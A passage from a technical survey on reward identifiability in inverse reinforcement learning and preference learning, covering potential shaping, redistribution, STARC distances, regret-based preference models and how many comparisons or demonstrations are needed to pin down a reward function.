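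The general argument is a telescoping sum. Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot starts. All policies gain or lose the same amount on average, so their ranking stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same discount factor.

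If a task ends, the potential of its final state has to be zero so that the shaping terms add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. That potential isn't allowed in a task that ends, because it is nonzero at the final state, so adding c there can change which behavior the reward prefers.

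Shaping changes some choice probabilities but not others. A noisily rational courier picks better actions more often than worse ones, and her choice in a state depends on the differences between the long-run values of the available actions. Shaping lowers all of those values by the same amount, Φ(s), so she behaves as before. Comparisons of complete trips from the same starting point also stay the same, but comparisons of short segments change. A customer choosing between one step of waiting in the square and one step of going there chooses waiting 73% of the time under the original reward and 27% of the time under the shaped reward.

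### Moving reward between possible next states

Suppose a ferry takes the robot to the north landing 80% of the time and to the south landing 20% of the time. One reward function gives +1 for landing north and −4 for landing south. Another gives −1 for north and +4 for south. The expected reward of taking the ferry is zero under both, so they give every policy the same value, although the first favours the north landing by 5 points and the second favours the south landing by 5 points.

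*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It preserves the ranking of policies and the behaviour of a noisily rational courier. It doesn't preserve comparisons of individual trips, since a customer comparing a trip that lands north with one that lands south would show which landing she prefers.

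Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. If a flood makes both landings equally likely, the two functions' expected rewards become −1.5 and +1.5. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change at all, then for any value, some redistribution that was harmless before the change gives the action that expected reward afterwards.

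According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Many more changes preserve the best policy but not the full ranking. In the example with the depot and the square, lowering the reward for waiting at the depot from 0 to −100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but always waiting at the depot, which used to tie with shuttling back and forth, now ranks far below it.

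To construct every change of this kind, choose a number Ψ(s) for each state, which will be the value of acting optimally from there. Then choose new rewards R′ so that

average of R′(s, a, next state) + γΨ(next state) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. How far the other actions fall short doesn't matter.

### What remains undetermined with unlimited data

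Skalse and colleagues work out which of these changes are undetectable from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it. In the table, "shaping*" means potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and an "unreachable" step is one the robot can never get to from a starting state. The last column comes from comparing the undetectable changes with the ones that preserve the ranking.

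| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Shaping*, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trips | Shaping*, scale, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
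| Optimal policy | Every change that preserves the best policy | No, only to find the best one |
| Noise-free comparisons of segments | Scale and rewards of impossible steps, and in some environments much more | Not always |
| Noise-free comparisons of complete trips | At least shaping*, scale and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |

The noisy comparisons here follow the Bradley–Terry model. The result for a noisily rational policy covers two common models of imperfect behaviour, including the maximum-entropy model.

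Noisy data narrow down the reward function more than noise-free data do, because how often a courier or customer makes mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. This holds only if the noise has the assumed form. A courier who picks a random action 10% of the time, regardless of what is at stake, reveals no more about the reward function than one who always acts optimally.

The results for policies also assume that the learner sees what the courier would do in every state, but in practice it sees only her trips. A noisily rational courier eventually tries every step she can reach, so seeing her trips instead of her full policy adds ambiguity only about the rewards for steps she can't reach. An optimal courier never visits some states, and her trips reveal very little about the rewards there.

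### Which data are enough for which use

To compare data with uses, Skalse and colleagues treat both as ways of sorting reward functions into groups. A data source puts two reward functions in the same group if they would produce the same data. A use puts them in the same group if they would give the same result. The data are enough for the use if no group from the data contains reward functions that the use separates. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that a reward function R produces and g(R) is the result of using it, the condition is

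f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and say that f is no more ambiguous than g. The same relation can compare two data sources. If we can compute g from f, then f ≤ g, because calculation can't restore lost information. For example, anyone who knows the long-run value of every action in every state can compute how a noisily rational courier behaves, and her most frequent action in each state shows what an optimal courier would do. The reverse calculations are impossible, so each step loses information.

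In a fixed environment, most of the data sources studied are enough to find the best policy. The exception is noise-free comparisons when outcomes are random, because the order of the outcomes doesn't determine whether a risk like the motorway shortcut is worth taking. Ranking all policies requires more information. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that noisily rational behaviour always determines the ranking. In any environment larger than a single state with two actions, however, some reward functions have the same optimal behaviour but rank the policies differently.

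Some data sources can't be ranked by how much they reveal about the reward. For example, the exact returns of complete trips rule out redistribution but leave some potential shaping undetermined. The long-run values of actions rule out that shaping, but they don't rule out redistribution. A learner with both can therefore narrow down the reward further than with either alone.

### Counting what is left to learn

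Suppose an environment has 10 states and 4 actions, and each action can lead to any state. A reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. The ranking of policies depends only on the average over next states, which leaves one number per state and action, or 40. Potential shaping can change these 40 numbers in 10 independent ways, one for each state's potential, which leaves 30. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that, for noisily rational agents, each class of equivalent reward functions has as many dimensions as there are states. Ignoring scale removes one more number from the 30, so ranking all policies takes 29.

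The courier's behaviour also takes 30 numbers to describe. In each of the ten states, a noisily rational courier has four action probabilities that add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth. Her behaviour therefore supplies as many numbers as the learner has to find. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithms of her action probabilities are themselves a reward function in the right class. If she waits 80% of the time when she is in the square, the learner can set the reward for waiting there to ln 0.8.

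If an optimal courier has a single best action in each state, she follows one of 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, and specifying which one takes 20 bits. If several actions can be equally good, each state has 15 possible sets of best actions, and specifying the set for every state takes about 39 bits. By comparison, placing each of the 29 numbers in one of ten intervals would take 96 bits. Her behaviour shows only that the actions she avoids are worse than the ones she takes. When there are no ties, small changes to any of the 400 numbers leave her best policy the same, so the reward functions that fit perfect demonstrations still vary in all 400 dimensions. Perfect demonstrations are still enough for a robot that only has to act as she does in the same environment.

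These counts, like the table, apply when the learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, has the right model of how people behave, and will use the reward in the environment where it learned it. For the count of 30, the learner must also know how noisy the courier's choices are. Otherwise it can't distinguish a courier with weak preferences and little noise from one with strong preferences and more noise, and it can identify only 29 numbers.

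Another assumption is that the reward can be any table of numbers. If the reward can depend only on the state, the example has 10 numbers to learn instead of 400, and most potential shaping is ruled out because it would make the reward depend on the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which noisily rational behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant: every non-constant potential must add different amounts for different actions in at least one state. The condition fails, for example, if all actions have the same effect, because the courier's choices then don't depend on which states she likes.

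*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for noisily rational behaviour to continuous states and actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential may differ from step to step. The transition probabilities and the starting-state distribution must still be fixed, and the rewards of events that never occur can still take any value.

### Choosing one member of each class

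It is hard to tell by looking whether two reward functions belong to the same class, and the numerical distance between them can be misleading. Suppose a designer copies the shaped reward for the depot and the square but forgets the penalty for leaving the square, so that the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. This faulty version is closer to the original than the shaped version is (a Euclidean distance of 1.4 rather than 2.4), but only the shaped version is equivalent to the original. The faulty one makes the robot shuttle back and forth forever to collect the reward for going to the square, although shuttling earns nothing under the original reward.

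A canonical form solves this by replacing each reward function with a fixed member of its class. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use canonical forms to define a family of distances between rewards. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". One of their canonical forms starts from any fixed policy π and computes the value V(s) of following it from each state. It then replaces the reward for each action with

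average of R(s, a, next state) + γV(next state) − V(s).

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by averaging over next states. The result shows how much better each action is than what π does on average. If π flips a coin between waiting and going, V is 0.25 at the depot and 0.75 in the square under the original reward, and the canonical forms are:

| Reward function | Wait at depot | Go to square | Wait in square | Go to depot |
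|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| Shaped | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
| Faulty | −0.375 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

The original and shaped rewards now match exactly. The two numbers for each place add up to zero, so only two of the four can be chosen independently. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, ten such constraints, one per state, would leave 30 of the 40 numbers independent, as before.

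The next step is to divide each canonical form by its length, which removes differences in scale. The last step is to measure the distance between the results, for example as half the Euclidean distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The shaped reward is then at distance 0 from the original, the faulty one at 0.75, and the negative of the original at 1.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. If the learned reward ranks policy A at least as high as policy B, switching from B to A loses at most a constant U times the distance. This loss is measured under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. There is also always such a pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance only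 by bounded factors. The constants can depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one environment but allow a large loss in another.

In simulations, the researchers compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The distance based on the canonical form above had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two older distances that remove shaping but not redistribution. Estimates were much less precise in a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where the researchers used a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, had an estimated distance of about 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The three rewards were ranked correctly,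 but 0.90 was too far from 0 to identify the shaped copy as equivalent to the true reward.

Other canonical forms use a different member of the class. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that every class of rewards related by potential shaping has exactly one member with the smallest sum of squares. Skalse's (2025) summary of the *STARC* paper describes a version that also covers redistribution. This version projects a reward onto the space orthogonal to all changes made by potential shaping or redistribution.

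A fixed choice also helps when fitting a reward to demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that potential shaping doesn't change the likelihood, so maximum likelihood can't select a single reward without a normalisation rule. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the classes when planning for the worst of several plausible rewards. Treating all rewards in a class as one objective doesn't change the best worst-case value.

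### If people judge by regret

All the results for comparisons assume that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of a step is the value of acting optimally from the current state minus the value of taking the chosen action and acting optimally afterwards. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and its negative replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry model.

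Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But each step away wastes one step and requires another to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

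Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of a given length determine which policies are optimal, with or without noise. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the segments that no other segment beats are exactly the optimal ones. These show which actions are optimal in each state.

The usual model can fail to identify the best policy in three situations. The first is when people make no mistakes and outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning r points or losing 10. The safe action is best at r = 9, and the gamble is best at r = 11. But people who judge by outcomes give the same answers in both cases, because for any positive r they prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. People who judge by regret would prefer the gamble at r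 = 11 even after seeing it lose. The second situation is when trips vary in length, because adding a constant to the reward for each step can change the best policy but doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. The third is when every segment is a single step, because the answers then contain no information about the discount factor.

This is compatible with the result from Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of segments determine almost the whole reward. They assume a known discount factor and let people compare segments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty segment. That comparison shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero, so it detects an added constant.

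Comparisons based on regret reveal less of the reward than these unrestricted comparisons do. With Bradley–Terry noise, people's answers would show exactly how much each action loses compared with the best one. Skalse and colleagues prove that these losses determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Noisily rational demonstrations reveal the same amount, which is 30 numbers out of 400 in the earlier example and is enough to rank all policies.

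Knox and colleagues also tested which model describes people better. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted the answers better and tended to produce better policies. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help the usual model, so the choice of clips didn't favour the regret model. Without that batch, the usual model produced policies worse than moving at random.

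However, the participants had learned the rewards in advance, as amounts of money, and the researchers excluded those who showed a poor understanding of the task. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

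## When interchangeable reward functions reduce the data needed

A learner that can use any reward function equivalent to the true one needs less information than a learner that must identify the true one exactly. The size of the reduction depends on the number of equivalence classes, which is easy to count in a small case.

### Counting rankings instead of functions

Suppose a customer has four delivery options, and the learner scores each with a whole number from 0 to 9. There are 10⁴, or 10,000, such reward functions. Many of them express the same ranking. For example, the scores (9, 5, 2, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 1) both put the first option at the top and the last at the bottom. A ranking without ties needs four different scores. There are 210 ways to pick four scores out of ten, and each fits a given ranking in exactly one way, so 210 functions express each such ranking. With ties, there are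 75 rankings in all:

| Kind of ranking | Rankings | Functions for each | Functions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 24 | 210 | 5,040 |
| Three different scores | 36 | 120 | 4,320 |
| Two different scores | 14 | 45 | 630 |
| All four tied | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | | 10,000 |

Picking out one function among 10,000 takes log₂10,000, or about 13.3 bits, while picking out one ranking among 75 takes about 6.2 bits. The learner only has to tell classes of interchangeable functions apart, so the number of classes replaces the number of functions in the logarithm.

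Counting classes instead of individual functions also works in the earlier bound for a customer who never makes mistakes, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, where N is the number of candidates. Functions that express the same ranking make the same predictions, so they can count as one candidate. With ε = δ = 0.05, this lowers the bound from 244 random comparisons to 146. But a learner that picks any function consistent with the answers makes the same predictions however the candidates are counted, so it never needed 244 comparisons. Counting classes only gives a better estimate of how many it needs.

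The robot needs less data when its task doesn't require the customer's full ranking. If there are no ties and the robot only has to find the customer's favourite, there are four classes of interchangeable reward functions instead of 24, and the minimum drops from 4.6 bits to 2. The full ranking takes five comparisons. The favourite takes three, because each of the other three options has to lose at least once. The number of classes therefore sets only a lower limit, and the number of comparisons needed may be higher.

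Noise-free comparisons cannot supply all 13.3 bits, because the 210 reward functions that share a ranking all produce the same comparison results. Learning the scores themselves requires a different kind of question.

### Why extra redundancy doesn't help

More redundancy in a model does not by itself reduce the data needed. If each option can score from 0 to 99, there are 100 million reward functions, and about 3.9 million of them express each ranking without ties, almost 19,000 times as many as with ten possible scores. But there are still 75 rankings, including those with ties, and finding the right one still takes 6.2 bits. The saving relative to the 26.6 bits needed to identify the exact function looks bigger only because there are more functions to choose from.

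Linear rewards behave the same way. Suppose the robot's designers record travel time in both minutes and seconds. The model now has five weights, but only one combination of the two time weights affects predictions, so there are still four numbers to learn. If the designers recorded each of the four features a thousand times, the model would have 4,000 weights. Putting d = 4,000 into the earlier bound for noisy answers, with a constant of 1 and δ = 0.05, gives about 400,000 comparisons for a typical margin error of 0.1. If the learner merges the copies, d is 4 and about 700 comparisons are enough.

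The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data a redundant model needs. Duplicating parameters doesn't rule out any preferences. To get by with less data, a learner has to rule some out, for example by assuming that only a few weights differ from zero.

### Large and small classes in Bayesian learning

The size of a class does matter to a Bayesian learner, which assigns a starting probability to every reward function and updates it after each answer. If all 10,000 functions start out equally likely, each ranking without ties has a probability of 2.1%, but complete indifference has only 0.1%. If the 75 rankings were equally likely instead, each would have a probability of 1.3%. Treating the functions as equally likely therefore favors clear preferences from the start, even if the designer didn't intend this.

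Such an assumption helps if it is right, but the learner needs extra answers if it is wrong. Suppose one class contains 210 functions that all give the park a margin of 1 over the street, and another contains 10 functions that all give the street a margin of 1 over the park. If all 220 functions are equally likely at first, the odds are 21 to 1 that the customer prefers the park. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice of the park multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.7, and each choice of the street divides them by e. A customer who prefers the street picks it 73% of the time, so the log odds move toward the street by an average of 0.46 per answer. Cancelling the initial odds takes a shift of ln 21, or about 3, which requires about seven answers. If she prefers the park, the learner starts with the equivalent of about seven answers in the park's favor.

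This handicap doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it eventually stops mattering, but it can be large in a model with many parameters. If one preference requires each of 100 extra parameters to lie in a particular tenth of its range, that preference's class is 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller, and cancelling the handicap takes about 500 answers. A designer can avoid this by giving equal probabilities to classes instead of functions, but only if they can work out what the classes are.

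### When a change in the environment splits a class

So far the classes have stayed the same throughout. But reward functions that are interchangeable for one task may not be for another. Suppose a courier can reach a customer by bridge, tunnel or ferry, and two reward functions fit her behaviour:

| Reward function | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| R₂ | 10 | 0 | 8 |

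An optimal courier takes the bridge under both reward functions. As long as the bridge stays open, a robot can use either function with zero regret, so the difference between them is redundant. If a flood closes the bridge, a robot using R₁ takes the tunnel and one using R₂ takes the ferry. The robot with the wrong function loses 8, so the difference is now ambiguity. More demonstrations on the bridge wouldn't resolve it, but one comparison between the tunnel and the ferry would, if the customer answers correctly.

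Potential shaping wouldn't have caused this problem, but S′-redistribution can, and so can changes that preserve only the best policy.

The number of classes therefore depends on which environments the robot may face. The next table shows this for ten routes without ties. The last column gives the fewest comparisons that are always enough if the customer makes no mistakes and the learner chooses each comparison based on the previous answers.

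| What may happen | What the robot needs to know | Classes | Bits | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes stay open | The best route | 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Any one route may close | The best two, in order | 90 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Any number of routes may close | The full ranking | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 22 |

Preparing for one closure takes only three more comparisons, while preparing for every combination of closures more than doubles the number. A company that knows where it will use the robot can skip many comparisons, but it may need them later if it moves the robot to another city.

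### Keeping every reward function that fits

A learner could keep all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations and choose among them once the task is known. For small state spaces, Metelli and colleagues' bounds put the number of queries needed to estimate this whole set in the billions, nearly all of them about the transition probabilities. A linear reward has only d weights, so one might expect it to require far fewer queries.

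Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. They show that the number of answers needed from the expert to estimate the whole set of reward functions consistent with her behaviour still grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if she always takes the same action in a given state and the learner can ask what she would do in any state.

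For example, suppose each trip starts at one of 1,000 junctions and involves one choice between a quiet road and a noisy one. The only feature is 1 for the quiet road and 0 for the noisy one. If the courier takes the quiet road at every junction, any weight from 0 to 1 fits. If she takes the noisy road at even one junction, only a weight of zero fits, which makes her indifferent everywhere. A learner that has seen her take the quiet road at 999 junctions still can't tell whether every weight from 0 to 1 fits or only zero does.

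The preprint of the same work, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (2024), calls the set "unstable" for this reason and considers two extra assumptions. The first is that nearby states have similar features. The data needed still depends on the number of states, because the expert's action in one state doesn't show what she does in nearby ones. The second is that the features of the expert's chosen action change slowly between nearby states. If different actions also have clearly different features, the learner can infer her actions in nearby states from her action in one, and only needs enough sample points to cover the state space.

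The number of sample points can still be large. If each point reveals the expert's actions within five metres, about 100 points cover a street a kilometre long, but a square kilometre takes over 12,000. The researchers add that this isn't much of a learning method, since it simply recovers the expert's whole policy under a stronger assumption.

If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the number of exploration trips needed depends on d and not on the number of states. In the linear setting, then, the expert's choices take more data to learn than the transitions, which is the opposite of the earlier result for small state spaces. This is because d features are enough to describe the transitions, but the expert's choices have no similar description.

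### Testing a reward function for compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the search for the whole set with a test that anyone can apply to a single proposed reward function. They measure how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under that function:

shortfall(r) = return of the best policy under r − return of the expert's policy under r.

A function that fits perfectly has a shortfall of zero. In their example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup, and always chooses the muffin. The table lists her true reward function and three alternatives. The last column shows how much true reward she would lose if a robot served her the food each function rates highest.

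| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Soup slightly ahead | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Soup far ahead | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The set of perfectly fitting functions excludes all three alternatives, even the one that is almost right. A test that allows a shortfall of up to 0.05 accepts the almost-right function and rejects the last one, but it also accepts the function that puts soup slightly ahead. A robot acting on that function would serve the food she hates. Lazzati and colleagues point out that no test based on demonstrations alone could prevent this, because a person who always eats muffins never shows what she thinks of cake or soup. A small shortfall means that the expert does nearly as well as possible under the proposed function, but the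 best policy under that function may still do badly by the expert's own standards.

The CATY-IRL algorithm (for "compatibility for IRL") first explores the environment to learn the transition probabilities, without using the demonstrations. Then, for each proposed reward function, it estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations and the best possible return from the exploration data. It accepts the function if the expert's shortfall, meaning the best possible return minus the expert's return, is below a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one for all reward functions at once. When this holds and the threshold is ε, the test accepts every perfectly fitting function and none with a true shortfall above 2ε.

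In linear problems with H steps per trip, this takes on the order of

H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) demonstrations and H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) exploration trips,

up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on how many states there are. Take trips of 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05, and the constants and extra logarithms set to 1. Ten features then require about 120,000 demonstrations and 52 million exploration trips, and a hundred features require 1.2 million and 4.1 billion.

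For small state spaces, where each state and action can have its own reward, the test saves less data. If it has to work for any reward function proposed later, exploration takes on the order of H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) trips for S states and A actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The number of trips needed to estimate the whole set grows at the same rate when the transition probabilities vary from step to step. If the learner knows in advance that it will have only a few reward functions to test, the S in the bracket disappears, which for 100 states and δ = 0.05 cuts exploration by a factor of about 34.

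The paper reports no experiments, and the researchers say that linear Markov decision processes are too restrictive an assumption for most real applications.

### What ambiguity can cost

The test can show a company that a reward function fits, but not how much the company could lose by relying on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to calculate this possible loss. They divide a reward-learning problem into the feedback and the application. The feedback leaves a set of reward functions, any of which could be the true one. The application is what someone wants to do with the reward, such as planning in a new environment, and it assigns a loss to every possible decision under every reward function in the set. Skalse and colleagues' condition f ≤ g shows only whether the data are enough for a use, while this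 framework also measures how far they fall short.

After the bridge closes, the application is choosing a new route, and the loss is the regret. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and act as if it were true, which here risks a loss of 8. They recommend choosing the decision whose worst-case loss is smallest. A robot that flips a coin between the tunnel and the ferry loses 4 on average under either function, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. The uninformativeness is 0 while the bridge is open and 4 once the bridge closes. One correct answer about the tunnel and the ferry brings it back to 0.

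The safest choice can be a reward function that is certainly false. An earlier version of the paper, Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), gives the example of a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. If he either always drives fast or breaks the limit only when he is late, the two corresponding reward functions predict 100 and 50 km/h for a day when he isn't late. Either prediction could be off by 50, but a prediction of 75 can be off by at most 25. A reward function that predicts 75 is therefore the safest, even though it can't be the true one.

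How much the safest choice helps depends on how the application measures loss. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the safest choice removes at most half of the worst-case error, and it removes exactly half in the driver example. If the loss is the Euclidean distance between reward functions, the safest choice always removes at least 29% of the worst-case error.

Regret doesn't behave like a distance, and the safest choice can sometimes eliminate it. Suppose the city also has a footbridge. One reward function rates the tunnel and the footbridge equally best, while another rates the ferry and the footbridge equally best. A robot that adopts the first function might take the tunnel, which could be a poor choice under the second. The footbridge is best under both, so taking it leaves no regret under either.

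Two applications may need different reward functions, because the safest choice for one may not be the safest for the other. This weakens one of the main arguments for learning a reward function, which is that a single one can be used in many settings.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return between the two policies under any reward function consistent with the feedback, and outputs the midpoint. The error is therefore at most half the distance between the two extremes. With finite data, the algorithm guarantees a loss of at most the uninformativeness plus ε. More data about the same demonstrations and comparisons reduces ε, but reducing the uninformativeness requires additional feedback, such as a comparison between two other trips.

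The researchers illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback consistent with her values, this difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm's estimate of 0.20 could be wrong by up to 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64.

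The actual error is only 0.19, but this is partly luck, because the true difference lies near the middle of the range. Since the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback aren't enough to determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment also gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it tests the calculation, not how much data the algorithm needs.

Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because they assume no probabilities are available for the different reward functions. The number of functions in a class then makes no difference, so they avoid the Bayesian learner's hidden assumptions. But a single far-fetched reward function can determine the decision.

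### The fewest comparisons that identify a compatible reward

A company that doesn't know its future applications could instead keep asking the customer to compare trips until every remaining reward function agrees with the customer about every pair. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) work out how many comparisons this takes in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*. They call reward functions that agree in this way compatible, a stricter use of the word than in CATY-IRL. In their setting, each combination of state and action has its own reward at each of H steps, and the learner can ask about any two sequences of states and actions, including ones the robot could never carry out.

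If the customer makes no mistakes and the learner must choose all its comparisons in advance, it needs at least H·SA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons in the worst case. If it can choose each comparison after seeing the previous answers, the minimum is on the order of H·SA·log₂(SA). For S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, the first minimum is 15,600 comparisons and the second is about 4,300, with the constant set to 1.

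A fixed list of comparisons has to include every pair, because any two options might be next to each other in the customer's ranking, and only a direct comparison can order two neighbours. For the four delivery options, that makes six comparisons instead of five. A learner that chooses each comparison as it goes can sort the options and skip pairs whose order follows from earlier answers.

Both formulas give lower limits, and tasks with several steps may need more comparisons. Ranking the options at each step doesn't show whether a trip that does better at one step is preferable to a trip that does better at another.

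Drago and colleagues measure the largest possible error in the reward for any one step. By this measure, leaving out even one necessary comparison can lead to an error as large as the maximum reward. Without the comparison, the learner can't tell which of two neighbouring options the customer prefers. One function that fits the answers might give the first option almost no reward and the second almost the maximum, while another does the opposite. A learner therefore can't skip a few comparisons and get only a slightly worse guarantee.

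However, this error causes large regret only if the two options are far apart in reward and the robot has to choose between them.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can also estimate the margins between options. The margin between A and C is the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C, so a learner that knows those two doesn't need to ask about A and C. If the learner were given the customer's exact choice probability for each comparison it asked about, n − 1 comparisons would be enough for a step with n options, as long as they connected all the options. Drago and colleagues call a smallest sufficient set of comparisons a basis. In the example with 40 options per step and 20 steps, a basis has 20 × 39 = 780 comparisons.

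In practice, the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and some bases are much better for this than others. Drago and colleagues rate a basis by its index V, which is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its comparisons, where p is the probability that the customer picks the first option. The best basis puts the options in order of reward and compares each with the next. The bound on the total number of answers is of order

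S⁴A⁴H · ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²),

up to logarithmic factors and provided the rewards aren't too large.

With five options worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, comparing neighbours gives an index of about 0.197. A chain in the order 1, 0, 4, 3, 2 includes a margin of 4, which lowers the index to about 0.018 and raises the bound by a factor of about 120. The real increase in data needed is probably smaller, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores that answers vary less when the margin is wide. The Fisher information suggests that the widest pair needs about 11 times as many answers as a neighbouring pair.

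The learner doesn't know the order of the options at first. Drago and colleagues' algorithm begins with all pairs, asks about each in turn, and drops those that almost certainly don't belong to a near-best basis. With suitable settings, the total number of answers, including those used to recover the reward, is of the same order as it would be if the learner had known the best basis from the start.

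With the constant set to 1, the bound for 40 options, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is still about 250 billion answers, even at the highest possible index of 1/4. It is this large partly because errors add up along a chain of 39 comparisons. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a compatible reward tends to take more comparisons than finding a good policy, which requires accuracy only in the situations the policy encounters.

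These counts would be far higher without assuming that a trip's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. With 40 options at each of 20 steps, there are about 10³² possible trips, and if a trip's reward could be unrelated to its steps, every trip would have to appear in at least one comparison. The assumption reduces the problem to 800 numbers, one for each option at each step. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only 20 of these are redundant, one per step, because adding the same constant to the reward of every option at a step doesn't change the predicted preferences.

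## Choosing questions, asking about features and sharing data

A learner that picks each comparison after seeing the previous answers can need far fewer comparisons, both in Drago and colleagues' setting and when the reward is linear and the goal is to learn its weights. A company can also ask customers directly about features, or reuse what it learned from earlier customers.

### Bisecting one weight

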